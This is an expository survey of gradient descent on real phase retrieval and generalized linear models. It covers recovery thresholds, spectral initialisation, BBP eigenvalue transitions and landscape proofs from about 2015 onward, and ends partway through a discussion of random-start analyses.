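# Gradient descent on phase retrieval and generalized linear models: when it recovers the signal, and what the loss landscape explains

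## The problem, the loss and the meaning of a recovery threshold

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering an unknown vector from the sizes of its projections on known directions, when the signs of those projections (or, for complex numbers, their phases) are missing. It arises in optics and X-ray crystallography, where a detector records the intensity of a wave but not its phase, and also in acoustics and quantum mechanics. A common approach starts from a guess and uses gradient descent to reduce the misfit between the guess and the measurements. The misfit is not a convex function of the guess, so the descent can stop at a wrong answer. When the directions are random, the outcome depends mostly on the number of measurements per unknown. Gradient descent fails when this ratio is low and succeeds when it is high. Since about 2015, mathematicians and statistical physicists have tried to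 find where this transition occurs and explain why.

These papers mostly study the real-valued version of the problem. The signal θ* is an unknown vector of length one in d dimensions. The data consist of n input vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each with d independent standard Gaussian entries, and the squares yᵢ² of the true projections yᵢ = xᵢ·θ*. An estimate θ, also of length one, has projections ŷᵢ = xᵢ·θ, and the task is to make every ŷᵢ² match yᵢ². Since θ* and −θ* produce identical data, finding either one counts as success. The overlap q = θ·θ* measures progress. It is 0 for an estimate that carries no information about the signal and ±1 for a perfect one. Because the data omit only the sign of each yᵢ, "sign retrieval" would be a more accurate name, as *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) acknowledges, but most papers keep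 the older name, "phase retrieval".

### One model in a family, and one limit

Phase retrieval is a generalized linear model, also called a single-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through one projection. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, write the label as φ(z, A), where z is the projection on the signal and A is random noise. Ordinary linear regression has φ = z + A, one-bit compressed sensing has φ = sign(z + A), and noiseless phase retrieval has φ = |z|. Since |z| and z² carry the same information, results about what can be recovered from the data hold for both, but the choice between them matters for gradient descent on a loss.

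The general problem is NP-hard (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024, *From Zero to Hero*), so nobody expects a fast algorithm that works for every set of inputs. The theory concerns typical random inputs, and it becomes sharp in the limit where n and d go to infinity while their ratio α = n/d, the number of samples per dimension, stays fixed. At finite d, an algorithm's success rate rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as α grows. In the limit, this rise can become a jump at a definite α, called the recovery threshold.

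Recovery can be weak or strong, and each has its own threshold. An algorithm with overlap q achieves weak recovery if |q| stays above some positive constant as d grows, and strong recovery if |q| tends to 1. Simulations don't reach exactly 1, so Bonnaire and colleagues count a run as strong recovery when |q| is at least 0.99.

Bonnaire and colleagues call α the "signal-to-noise ratio", as do Maillard and his co-authors in the 2026 paper, which can be confusing because the labels in both papers are exact. The "noise" comes from having a limited sample, not from errors in the labels. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, allow for label noise by adding an independent error to each label. Under the squared loss, this only adds a constant, the variance of the error, to the average loss, so the average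 landscape keeps its shape. The sample ratio α governs how far the loss on the actual data departs from that average. Below, α is always the sample ratio, and "signal strength" means the size of the signal relative to label noise.

### Descending on a sphere

The loss on the data is an average over samples,

R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the misfit on one sample. The plain choice is the squared loss ℓ = (ŷ² − y²)², which Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, use. Conventions differ from paper to paper: some authors give the signal length √d and the inputs length one, or sum over samples where others average. The projections keep the same size either way, so the thresholds in α do not move.

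Because θ must keep length one, it lives on a sphere, and the relevant gradient is the part of the ordinary gradient that lies along the sphere's surface:

grad R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) P xᵢ.

Here ℓ′ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to ŷ, and P removes a vector's component along θ. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from θ, then rescales θ to its original length. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves continuously in the direction of steepest descent. Theorists mostly analyse gradient flow and use gradient descent in their simulations.

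Points where the gradient vanishes are critical points. What happens near one depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which on the sphere has the form

Hess R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (P xᵢ)(P xᵢ)ᵀ − μP.

Each sample contributes to the Hessian a rank-one matrix built from its input, multiplied by a curvature weight wᵢ, the second derivative of ℓ with respect to ŷ. The term μ, the average of ŷᵢ ℓ′(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), accounts for the curvature of the sphere and shifts all eigenvalues by the same amount. The loss curves downwards along any eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, and the number of negative eigenvalues is called the index. A critical point of index zero is a local minimum if no eigenvalue is exactly zero. A critical point with both negative and positive eigenvalues is a saddle, from which gradient descent can still escape. A local minimum other than ±θ* is called spurious.

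At a marginally stable minimum, the eigenvalues of the Hessian reach down to zero without a gap, so a slight change in the landscape can create a downhill direction. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues assume that the minima which trap gradient flow from a random start are of this type, an assumption they take from the physics of disordered materials.

Maillard and his co-authors explain in the 2026 paper that, once q is fixed, the joint distribution of the gradient and Hessian depends only on the pairs of projections (ŷᵢ, yᵢ). The distribution of these pairs over the samples, called the label law, therefore determines the overall spread of the eigenvalues. At a random start, ŷ and y are nearly independent standard Gaussians, but after a single step of descent they are already correlated. Most of the difficulty in the theory is finding the label law at the points where the descent ends up.

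### Where a random start lies

A random start has almost no overlap with the signal. The squares of the d coordinates of θ add up to one, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. If one axis points along the signal, the overlap is the coordinate on that axis, and its typical size is about 1/√d. This is 0.044 at d = 512, a common size in simulations, and 0.01 at d = 10,000. Ben Arous and colleagues note that the chance of a random start reaching a fixed positive overlap is exponentially small in d. Nearly the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, the set of points where q = 0.

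What gradient descent would do from there with unlimited data is easy to work out. For an estimate with overlap q, the pair (ŷ, y) consists of two standard Gaussians with correlation q, for which the averages of ŷ⁴ and y⁴ are both 3 and the average of ŷ²y² is 1 + 2q². Expanding the square gives

E(ŷ² − y²)² = 3 − 2(1 + 2q²) + 3 = 4(1 − q²).

Ben Arous and colleagues prove a general formula for single-layer models that gives the same expression. The average loss has its maximum value, 4, everywhere on the equator and falls steadily to 0 at the signal and at its mirror image. It has no spurious minima, so gradient flow on it would reach ±θ* from every starting point off the equator.

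Gradient flow on 4(1 − q²) would start slowly, because the slope along the sphere has size 8|q|√(1 − q²), which vanishes at q = 0. The overlap obeys dq/dt = 8q(1 − q²), so a small overlap grows like e^(8t). Starting from 1/√d, it takes a time of about (log d)/16 to reach order one, which is 0.39 at d = 512 and 0.86 at d = 1,000,000. This delay is modest at any d a computer can handle, but it diverges as d goes to infinity. If a theory sends d to infinity first and then follows the flow for a finite time, the overlap starts at zero and stays there. Simulations at d = 512 start with a small nonzero overlap, so they can succeed at values of α where the infinite-dimensional theory predicts failure.

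Ben Arous and colleagues classify problems by this flatness. They expand the average loss in powers of q around the equator and call the degree of the first non-zero term after the constant the information exponent. Phase retrieval has exponent 2. A ReLU label, max(0, z), has exponent 1, so the average loss already slopes towards the signal at the equator. The label z³ − 3z has exponent 3, so the loss there is even flatter than in phase retrieval.

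Spurious minima come from having finitely many samples. At fixed α, the loss on the data does not converge to its average, because the estimate has d adjustable coordinates and n grows only in proportion to d. At a random start, the average loss pulls the estimate towards the signal with strength 8/√d, or 0.35 at d = 512. The gradient on the data also has a random part, spread over all the directions unrelated to the signal, whose length for the squared loss is √(192/α). With six samples per dimension this is about 5.7, sixteen times the pull towards the signal. Following the random part lowers the loss without systematically moving the estimate away from the signal. The estimate can therefore fit the samples better and better while its overlap with the signal hardly changes, and it may end in a minimum that exists only because of those particular samples.

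### Two losses and their curvature weights

The second derivative of the squared loss with respect to ŷ is the curvature weight w = 12ŷ² − 4y². At the signal, ŷ = y, so every weight is 8y² and none is negative. At a random start, a weight is negative when y² exceeds 3ŷ², which happens with probability exactly one third for independent Gaussians. A third of the samples therefore contribute negative curvature, each along its own input vector.

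A few samples have strongly negative weights. The weight has no lower bound, because y² can be arbitrarily large. Among 5,120 samples (α = 10 at d = 512), the largest y² is typically near 14, and a sample with y² that large and a small ŷ has a weight around −55. The largest y² grows like 2 log n, so the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a random start decreases without bound as the dimension rises. Its eigenvector points mostly along one unusual input and has almost no overlap with the signal.

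Bonnaire et al. and later Maillard et al. avoid this by dividing the loss by a + y², where a is a positive constant. The misfit becomes roughly a relative error, so samples with very large labels no longer dominate. The weight becomes (12ŷ² − 4y²)/(a + y²). Since y²/(a + y²) is below one, the weight stays above −4 for any data. From here on, "normalised loss" refers to this version.

| | Squared loss | Normalised loss |
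|---|---|---|
| Loss on one sample | (ŷ² − y²)² | (ŷ² − y²)²/(a + y²) |
| Curvature weight | 12ŷ² − 4y² | (12ŷ² − 4y²)/(a + y²) |
| Lower bound on the weight | none | −4 |
| Average loss at overlap q | 4(1 − q²) | about (1 − q²)(1.93 − 0.56q²) for a = 1 |
| Average curvature towards the signal, at the equator | −8 | about −5 for a = 1 |

The two average landscapes have the same form: a flat top at the equator, two minima at ±θ* and nothing else to stop a descent. The difference is in the spectrum of the Hessian on finite data. With weights bounded below, the eigenvalues form a continuous bulk with a definite lower edge. Bonnaire and colleagues call this hard edge crucial to their analysis because they look for a single eigenvalue below it. If the bulk extends towards minus infinity, no eigenvalue can lie below it. The drawback of the normalisation is that thresholds depend on the loss, so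 a threshold computed for the squared loss cannot be used for the loss with a = 1.

### An eigenvalue that leaves the bulk

The separation of one eigenvalue from the rest is the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who described it in 2005 for sample covariance matrices. A simpler example shows the mechanism. Take a large symmetric matrix X of Gaussian noise, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2σ to 2σ, and add to it a rank-one term s·uuᵀ, where u is a hidden direction of length one and s > 0 is its strength. One might expect the largest eigenvalue to rise gradually with s. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give the limits for large matrices:

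- If s ≤ σ, the largest eigenvalue stays at 2σ, and its eigenvector has zero overlap with u.
- If s > σ, the largest eigenvalue is s + σ²/s, which lies outside the bulk, and its eigenvector has squared overlap 1 − σ²/s² with u.

With σ = 1, a hidden term of strength 0.9 has no visible effect on the top of the spectrum. At strength 1.25, the top eigenvalue is 2.05, barely outside the bulk, but the squared overlap is already 0.36. At strength 2, the top eigenvalue is 2.5 and the squared overlap is 0.75.

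A number z outside the spectrum of X is an eigenvalue of X + s·uuᵀ exactly when Σₖ uₖ²/(z − λₖ) = 1/s, where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of X and the uₖ are the components of u along its eigenvectors. If u is unrelated to X, every uₖ² is close to one over the dimension, and the left side becomes the average of 1/(z − λ) over the bulk. This average decreases from 1/σ to 0 as z moves from the edge 2σ to infinity, so the equation has a solution only if 1/s < 1/σ, which means s > σ. When s is below σ, no eigenvalue can leave the bulk, and the hidden direction spreads over a great many eigenvectors. Reversing all signs gives the same result for the smallest eigenvalue when the added term is −s·uuᵀ, which is the case that matters for gradient descent.

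In the Hessian of phase retrieval, the sample ratio α plays the role of the strength. Bonnaire and colleagues remark that if all the weights were equal to 1, the first term of the Hessian would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard eigenvalue distribution of a sample covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues would then lie between (1 − 1/√α)² and (1 + 1/√α)², which is 0.25 to 2.25 at α = 4 and 0.81 to 1.21 at α = 100. The bulk also narrows with more data when the weights are unequal, though the formulas change. The curvature along θ* at a random start is an average over n samples, so it stays near the value in the table's last row at every α. At small α, the bulk is wide enough to hide that direction. Once α is large enough, one negative eigenvalue separates from the bulk's lower edge, and its eigenvector has a definite overlap with the signal.

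The toy model assumes, for simplicity, that its rank-one term is independent of the noise. In the Hessian, a sample's weight depends on y, and hence on the input's component along the signal. This dependence produces the outlier. It also makes the α at which the outlier appears depend on the label law, and so on where in the landscape one computes the Hessian. The transition at a random start can therefore be quite different from the transition at the minimum that descent reaches from it.

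### What the data allow

Three reference values for noiseless real phase retrieval help in judging any threshold for gradient descent. They come from Barbier and colleagues, who calculated the best accuracy that any method, however slow, could reach for signals with independent random entries.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues summarise the result that below α = 0.5, or half a sample per dimension, no estimator does better than a random guess in the limit. Above this threshold, efficient algorithms achieve weak recovery, some of them by taking the leading eigenvector of a suitable matrix. Recovery fails below the threshold because of the symmetry between θ* and −θ*. A label that is even in the projection gives no first-order information about the direction, so the second-order information, added up over the samples, has to exceed the sampling noise.

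Full recovery is possible in principle from α = 1. Counting equations makes this plausible. With the missing signs known, the data would be n linear equations in d unknowns. If n is below d, each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns has solutions, so the data cannot identify the true one. Once n exceeds d, a wrong pattern generally gives contradictory equations, and searching through all patterns would find the signal, though in exponentially long time. *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) gives α = 2 as the corresponding value for complex signals and extends the analysis to a broad class of correlated inputs.

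The third value is α ≈ 1.128, usually rounded to 1.13, above which Barbier and colleagues find that approximate message passing recovers a dense signal, one without zero entries. This algorithm keeps a running mean and variance for each coordinate of the signal and updates them from the residuals. In the limit, a recursion in a couple of scalar quantities predicts its overlap after every step. Zero overlap is a fixed point of the recursion by symmetry, so they make the label function inside the algorithm very slightly asymmetric to get it started. Between 1 and 1.13 the data determine the signal, but Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient method that finds it, and they tend to conjecture that none exists.

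Message passing has an advantage over gradient descent because its updates use the exact distribution of the signal and the exact rule that produces the labels. Gradient descent uses only the slope of a chosen loss. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues say they studied gradient descent on phase retrieval because the problem's optimal performance is known, not to compete with better algorithms. Any samples gradient descent needs beyond 1.13 per dimension can therefore be attributed to the landscape and to how the descent moves through it.

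## 2015–2019: starting gradient descent from a spectral estimate

At a random start, the sampling noise in the gradient is many times stronger than the pull towards the signal. In the mid-2010s, statisticians got round this by computing a rough estimate of θ* with linear algebra and running gradient descent from there. To prove recovery, they then only had to control the loss in a small neighbourhood of the signal.

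### Wirtinger flow step by step

*Phase Retrieval via Wirtinger Flow* (Candès, Li and Soltanolkotabi, 2014) developed the best-known version. The name comes from the Wirtinger derivative, which extends the gradient to real-valued functions of complex variables. For real signals, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss. The length of θ is not fixed, so gradient descent has to estimate the signal's length as well as its direction.

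The start comes from the data matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Inputs with a large component along θ* have large labels, so they get more weight in M, which makes M larger in that direction. Along θ*, the average of M is E[y⁴] = 3. Along any perpendicular direction, the input's component is independent of the label, and the average is 1. The mean of M is therefore I + 2θ*θ*ᵀ, whose leading eigenvector is θ*. With finite data, the leading eigenvector of M only approximates θ*. Candès and colleagues compute this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by M, 50 times in their experiments. They then get the spectral estimate θ₀ by scaling the eigenvector so that its squared length equals the average label, which estimates the squared length of the signal.

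From θ₀ the descent repeats the update

θ ← θ − (η/‖θ₀‖²) · (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ² − yᵢ²) ŷᵢ xᵢ,

where η is the step size. For a signal of length one and a fixed θ, the average update is a gradient step on

F(θ) = ‖θ‖² − (θ·θ*)² + ¾(‖θ‖² − 1)².

The first two terms penalise a wrong direction, and the last term penalises a wrong length. When θ has length one, F equals 1 − q², which is the average loss from the previous section up to a constant factor.

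The theorem has two parts. With enough samples, θ₀ lies within one eighth of the signal's length from θ* or −θ*. From any point in that region, every step then shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor. To see why, let h be the difference between θ and the nearer of ±θ*, and g the gradient at θ. Suppose that for some positive constants A and B

g·h ≥ ‖h‖²/A + ‖g‖²/B.

After a step of size η, the squared distance to the signal is

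‖h − ηg‖² = ‖h‖² − 2η g·h + η²‖g‖² ≤ (1 − 2η/A)‖h‖² − η(2/B − η)‖g‖².

If η is at most 2/B, the last term cannot increase the distance, so each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 2η/A and the estimate never leaves the region. The downhill direction only has to point sufficiently towards the signal, so the loss does not have to be convex.

Candès and colleagues prove the inequality for all points in the region at once. They need this because the descent uses the same samples at every step, so the current θ depends on the data, and an average computed for a fixed θ does not apply to it. Netrapalli, Jain and Sanghavi, who introduced the spectral start, had avoided this problem by using fresh samples at every step. Candès and colleagues object that nobody would use measured data only once in practice.

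The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times d log d and η to be at most of order 1/d, so it gives no threshold in the limit where α stays fixed. Its requirements also look far stricter than necessary, since about 4.5 samples per dimension were enough for exact recovery with high probability in experiments with complex signals at d = 128. The starting region is also small. A point within one eighth of θ* has an overlap of at least 0.992, which Bonnaire and colleagues would already count as strong recovery because their cut-off is 0.99.

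### Large labels and small steps

The logarithm in the sample size comes from a few samples with very large labels, as *Solving Random Quadratic Systems of Equations Is Nearly as Easy as Solving Linear Systems* (Chen and Candès, 2015) explains. Let xₖ be the input with the largest label. In its own direction, this sample adds yₖ²‖xₖ‖²/n to M, which is about yₖ²/α. At d = 512 and α = 4, the largest of the 2,048 values of y² is typically about 12, so the sample adds about 3, as much as the whole data set adds on average along the signal. The leading eigenvector may then point towards xₖ instead of θ*. Because the largest label grows with n, the problem gets worse with dimension unless α grows too.

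Chen and Candès drop every label more than nine times the average before computing the eigenvector. For Gaussian inputs, this removes about 0.3% of the samples. They tested the method on a 320 × 1280 pixel photograph, using simulated diffraction measurements through twelve random masks. The plain spectral estimate had a relative error of 1.41, about what an unrelated image would give. Truncation lowered the error to 0.48, and fifty descent steps then reduced it to 0.00002. An error of 0.48 is far outside the one-eighth region, so descent can succeed from a much worse start than the 2014 theorem assumes.

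They also truncate during the descent. Their loss comes from the Poisson model of photon counts, and each sample contributes to the gradient in proportion to (yᵢ² − ŷᵢ²)/ŷᵢ, which becomes very large when ŷᵢ is close to zero. At each step they leave out samples whose ŷᵢ is unusually small or large, or whose misfit is far above average. With both truncations, they prove exact recovery from a constant times d samples, using a step size that does not shrink with d. The theorem does not give the constant. At d = 1,000 and α = 8, the whole method took about four times as much computation as solving the linear problem with the signs known.

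In 2018 Cong Ma and colleagues kept the plain algorithm and improved its analysis. The step size of order 1/d is small enough to be safe even at points that the descent never visits. For example, if θ differs from θ* by one eighth in the direction of one input xₖ, then ŷₖ is about √d/8 and the curvature weight of that sample is about 0.19d, so only a very small step is safe there.

To show that the descent stays away from such points, Ma and colleagues compare it with n imaginary runs, each leaving out one sample. The run without sample k is independent of xₖ, so its error has only a small projection on xₖ, of order √(log n) at most. Leaving out one sample hardly changes the path, so the real run's error also has a small projection on xₖ. Along such a path the curvature is at most of order log d. The step size can then be of order 1/log d, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy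 falls from order d to order log d. The required sample size did not improve, and Chen and Shen (2025) note in *Learning single index model with gradient descent* that the known bounds on the Hessian of the plain squared loss still require n of order d log d.

### The exact transition of the spectral estimate

None of these results says how good the spectral estimate is at a given α. Lu and Li (2017), in *Phase Transitions of Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Nonconvex Estimation*, answered that for generalized linear models with Gaussian inputs. Write Y for the label and G for the true projection, a standard Gaussian. The data matrix becomes

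D = (1/n) Σᵢ T(Yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the preprocessing function T turns labels into weights. Lu and Li take T to be bounded and non-negative. They prove that the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and the signal converges to a definite value, which is zero at small α and positive at large α. In most of the models they studied, the change happens at a single threshold. Below it, the gap between the two largest eigenvalues closes as d grows, so repeated multiplication by D also becomes an inefficient way to find the eigenvector.

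This is a BBP transition, although the signal enters D through the weights and not as a separate added term. In Lu and Li's formulas, the threshold is

α_c = E[u²] / (E[u(G² − 1)])², with u = T/(λ − T),

where λ is a number that the theory determines. The toy model of the previous section has the same structure. The hidden strength s corresponds to E[u(G² − 1)], the noise level σ² corresponds to E[u²]/α, and the eigenvalue separates when s exceeds σ.

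The simplest preprocessing gives weight 1 to samples with a label above some cut-off and 0 to the rest. Then u is proportional to T, and λ cancels. For noiseless phase retrieval with a cut-off of 1.5, this keeps 22% of the samples, and the threshold is α = 1.04. Above it, Lu and Li's formula for the squared overlap becomes

q² = (α − 1.04)/(α + 2.17).

The overlap is 0.48 at α = 2, 0.69 at α = 4 and 0.86 at α = 10. Lu and Li's simulations at d = 4,096, averaged over 16 runs, agree closely with the theory. The Wirtinger flow theorem uses a conservative starting condition, an overlap of 0.992, which by the same formula takes about 200 samples per dimension with this preprocessing.

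### Where the threshold of 0.5 comes from

The threshold depends on T, so one can look for the best T. Let m(Y) = E[G² − 1 | Y] be the best prediction of G² − 1 from the label. Since u depends only on the label, E[u(G² − 1)] equals E[u·m], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its square by E[u²]·E[m²]. No preprocessing can therefore bring the threshold below 1/E[m²], and u = m would reach this value. Hence, for the best spectral estimate,

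1/α = E[ (E[G² − 1 | Y])² ].

Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, prove this formula. They write the right side as an integral over y of

(E_G[p(y|G)(G² − 1)])² / E_G[p(y|G)],

where p(y|G) is the density of the label given the projection. By Bayes' rule, this is the density of the label at y times m(y)², so the integral is the mean square of m.

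In noiseless phase retrieval, the label determines G², so m = G² − 1. The mean square of m is the variance of G², which is 3 − 1 = 2, so the threshold is α = 1/2. This matches the previous section's limit on all estimators, which Mondelli and Montanari also prove in the limit of vanishing noise. An eigenvector calculation can therefore detect the signal with as few samples as any other method.

T must take negative values to reach 1/2, which Lu and Li's analysis excluded. The condition u = m makes T proportional to 1 − 1/y², which is negative for labels below 1 and goes to minus infinity as the label approaches zero. For a given α above 1/2, Mondelli and Montanari use (y² − 1)/(y² + √(2α) − 1), which is bounded. At α = 0.6, a label of zero has weight −10.5, and no label has a weight above 1. Earlier methods drew their information from the largest labels, and this one also uses the smallest,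 whose inputs are nearly perpendicular to the signal. The negative weights push the eigenvector away from those inputs.

The formula for α_c gives the thresholds for several choices in noiseless real phase retrieval:

| Weight given to a label y² | Threshold for weak recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 above a cut-off of 1.5, otherwise 0 | 1.04 |
| 1 above the best cut-off (about 2.7), otherwise 0 | 0.87 |
| Best non-negative weights | 0.62 |
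| Best weights of either sign | 0.50 |

The gain carries over to less idealised measurements. Mondelli and Montanari tested the methods on a digital image of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, using simulated diffraction patterns. The signed weights gave a good estimate from four patterns, while Chen and Candès's truncation needed twelve for a similar result.

Label noise raises the threshold. Suppose Y = G² + noise, where the noise is independent of G with mean zero and variance σ². The best linear prediction of G² − 1 from Y is

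2(Y − 1)/(2 + σ²),

because the covariance of G² and Y is 2 and the variance of Y is 2 + σ². The mean square of this prediction is 4/(2 + σ²). The conditional expectation predicts at least as well, so its mean square is at least as large, and

α ≤ (2 + σ²)/4.

The bound is 0.5 without noise, 0.525 at σ² = 0.1 and 1 at σ² = 2, where the noise has the same variance as the squared projection. For complex signals, the squared modulus of the projection has variance 1, and the same argument gives α ≤ 1 + σ². Mondelli and Montanari prove that the complex threshold is 1 + σ² plus smaller terms when σ² is small, so the linear bound is accurate to first order in σ².

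The formula applies only to spectral estimates. In a linear model, weak recovery is possible at any α above zero. Mondelli and Montanari construct a noisy two-valued label for which the average of G² is 1 given either value. Then m is zero, so no spectral estimate of this form works at any α, though other estimators succeed at a finite α.

The spectral estimate is also related to gradient descent. In *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) point out that D is the Hessian of the quadratic loss (1/2n) Σᵢ T(Yᵢ)(xᵢ·θ)². An eigenvalue outside the bulk of D therefore marks a direction in which this loss has curvature related to the signal. The Hessian of phase retrieval has the same form, except that its weights also depend on ŷ, and a similar outlier equation applies to it. Krzakala and colleagues extend the theory to labels that depend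 on several projections and prove that the best spectral method in that setting has the same weak-recovery threshold as approximate message passing.

### Following the descent from a spectral start

Lu and Li's formula gives the overlap at the start of the descent. Chen and Shen calculate what happens afterwards, at fixed α and in the limit of large d. Their result requires the entries of the inputs to be independent, but not necessarily Gaussian. The preprocessing function must be bounded, non-negative and smooth enough, and α must exceed that function's spectral threshold. The derivative of the loss must have bounded first and second derivatives.

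The analysis uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems that replaces the d interacting coordinates of θ with one representative random coordinate. A second random process describes the predicted projection ŷ on a representative sample. The spectral estimate and the signal both have length √d, and q₀ is their overlap. The representative coordinate starts as q₀ times the signal's coordinate plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − q₀².

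Correlation functions and response functions connect the steps. Correlation functions are averages of the product of the coordinate at two different steps, or of the coordinate and the signal; the second average gives the overlap. Response functions measure how much a small push at one step changes later steps. Together they determine the distribution of ŷ at the current step, which determines the average force and the noise acting on the coordinate at the next step. Because the spectral start is computed from the same data as the descent, there are extra response terms, which vanish when the start is independent of the data.

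Chen and Shen prove that the coordinates and projections of the actual descent follow these equations over any fixed number of steps, so the equations give the label law at each of those steps. A fixed number of steps is useful here because the overlap is positive from the start. The theorem does not cover a random start, whose delay of order log n exceeds any fixed number of steps as n grows.

To describe where the descent ends, Chen and Shen also require that, after a bounded number of steps, θ stays in a convex region where every eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds some positive constant. The descent then converges exponentially fast, the influence of the starting point fades, and a set of fixed-point equations describes the limit. They check the condition for noiseless phase retrieval with a modified squared loss that ignores samples where ŷ or y is very large. For α above some unspecified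 constant, the spectral estimate lies within one fifth of the signal's length from θ*, the Hessian is positive definite throughout that neighbourhood, and the descent converges to the signal.

The plain squared loss does not meet their conditions because its curvature is unbounded. Chen and Shen wrote in 2025 that signal recovery on this loss at fixed α still had no rigorous proof, even for gradient flow from a spectral start.

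### Random starts also worked

Practitioners used random starts long before this theory existed. The Gerchberg–Saxton algorithm of 1972 starts from a random guess and alternately corrects it to fit the measured intensities and any prior knowledge of the signal. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that such methods often work well but seem to rely heavily on that prior knowledge. Gradient descent, which uses no such knowledge, often recovered the signal from a random start too. Researchers have since studied random starts for variants of Wirtinger flow, including one with a non-smooth loss in *Convergence Analysis of Reshaped Wirtinger Flow with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2025).

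Contraction near the signal cannot explain these successes, because a random start lies far outside the neighbourhoods in which Candès and colleagues or Chen and Shen control the loss. At the sample ratios where descent succeeds, either the landscape between the equator and the signal has no traps, or it has traps and descent avoids them.

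## 2016–2022: proofs that the landscape has no bad minima, and the fight over a logarithm

Sun, Qu and Wright (2016), in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, gave the first proof that the landscape can have no spurious minima. They first ran gradient descent on the squared loss from 100 random starting points, using one fixed complex signal with d = 100 and one fixed set of 5d log d measurements, about 23 per dimension. Every run ended at the signal, which would be surprising if the loss had many spurious minima. They then proved that with at least C·d log³ d Gaussian measurements, for some constant C, there is a probability close to one that the loss has no spurious minima and that every saddle has a direction of negative curvature.

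### Three regions

Sun and colleagues do not fix the length of θ, and this changes the shape of the average landscape. For real signals, the average loss is four times the function from the analysis of Wirtinger flow,

F(θ) = ‖θ‖² − (θ·θ*)² + ¾(‖θ‖² − 1)².

On the unit sphere, the loss is at its maximum along the whole equator, where the estimate is perpendicular to the signal. If the length can vary, such an estimate can lower the loss by shrinking until ‖θ‖² = 1/3. These shorter perpendicular vectors are saddles, where F has curvature 2 along θ, −2 towards the signal and 0 in all other directions. The only other critical points are a maximum at the origin and the two minima at ±θ*.

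Sun and colleagues show that the loss on the actual data keeps this structure. They divide the space into three regions:

- Around the origin and the saddles, the loss has negative curvature in the direction of the signal.
- Within 0.38 of the signal's length from the signal, the loss is strongly convex along the line to the signal.
- Everywhere else, the gradient is bounded away from zero.

A local minimum has zero gradient and no negative curvature, so it can only lie in the region close to the signal, where the signal is the only critical point.

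Sun and colleagues proved this with one-sided bounds. For many other generalized linear models, one can show that the gradient and the Hessian are close to their averages at all points at once. Here that would take about d² samples, because the loss contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables and a few samples can dominate a sum. One-sided bounds avoid this problem because one huge term can push a sum of non-negative terms far above its average, but the sum is very unlikely to fall far below it. Huge terms can therefore make the gradient unexpectedly large, which does no harm, but not unexpectedly small. Most of the proof works with d log d samples. The third power of the logarithm comes from one part of the large-gradient region, where the terms can have either sign.

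The theorem describes the loss, not any particular algorithm. Sun and colleagues used it to prove that a trust-region method, which minimises a quadratic approximation to the loss within a small ball at each step, finds the signal in polynomial time. For plain gradient descent, the geometry implies convergence from almost every starting point but gives no useful bound on how long it takes. Gradient descent slows down near saddles, and on some functions it takes exponentially long to get past them.

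### How long plain gradient descent takes

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, answered the question of time by following the descent itself. Let s be the component of θ along the signal and p the length of the rest. With unlimited data, a gradient step of size η on F changes them to

s ← [1 + 3η(1 − s² − p²)] s,

p ← [1 + η(1 − 3s² − 3p²)] p.

A random start has s ≈ 1/√d and p ≈ 1. At first p shrinks towards 1/√3, the length of the saddles. There the bracket for s equals 1 + 2η, so the signal component s grows exponentially, by 20% per step when η = 0.1. At that rate, going from 1/√d to 0.5 takes about 15 steps at d = 1,000 and 34 steps at d = 1,000,000. The distance to the signal hardly changes during most of this phase, even though s is growing. Once s is large, p decays and a second phase begins, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor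 per step. Reaching an error ε takes on the order of log d steps in the first phase and log(1/ε) in the second. In simulations with α = 10 and d between 100 and 1,000, Chen and colleagues reached five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

With finite data, noise in the gradient could drown the small initial s. The noise along the signal comes from the sum

(1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ² − yᵢ²) ŷᵢ yᵢ.

If θ were independent of the data, this sum would differ from its average by about 1/√n. Since s starts near 1/√d, n would only need to exceed d by a few logarithmic factors. But Chen and colleagues, like Candès and colleagues, use the same data at every step, so θ depends on the data after the first step. At some points chosen with knowledge of the inputs, the noise is of order one, and they have to prove that the descent stays away from these points.

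Chen and colleagues start from the leave-one-out runs that Cong Ma and colleagues had used for spectral starts. These runs show that θ depends very little on any single input, but a weak dependence on every sample could still add up in the sum above. They therefore add another imaginary run, in which they replace the sign of each true projection yᵢ with a random one. The labels stay the same because they depend only on yᵢ². This run does not depend on the original signs, yet it stays close to the real run. The original signs are therefore random and nearly independent of θ, so the terms in the sum largely cancel.

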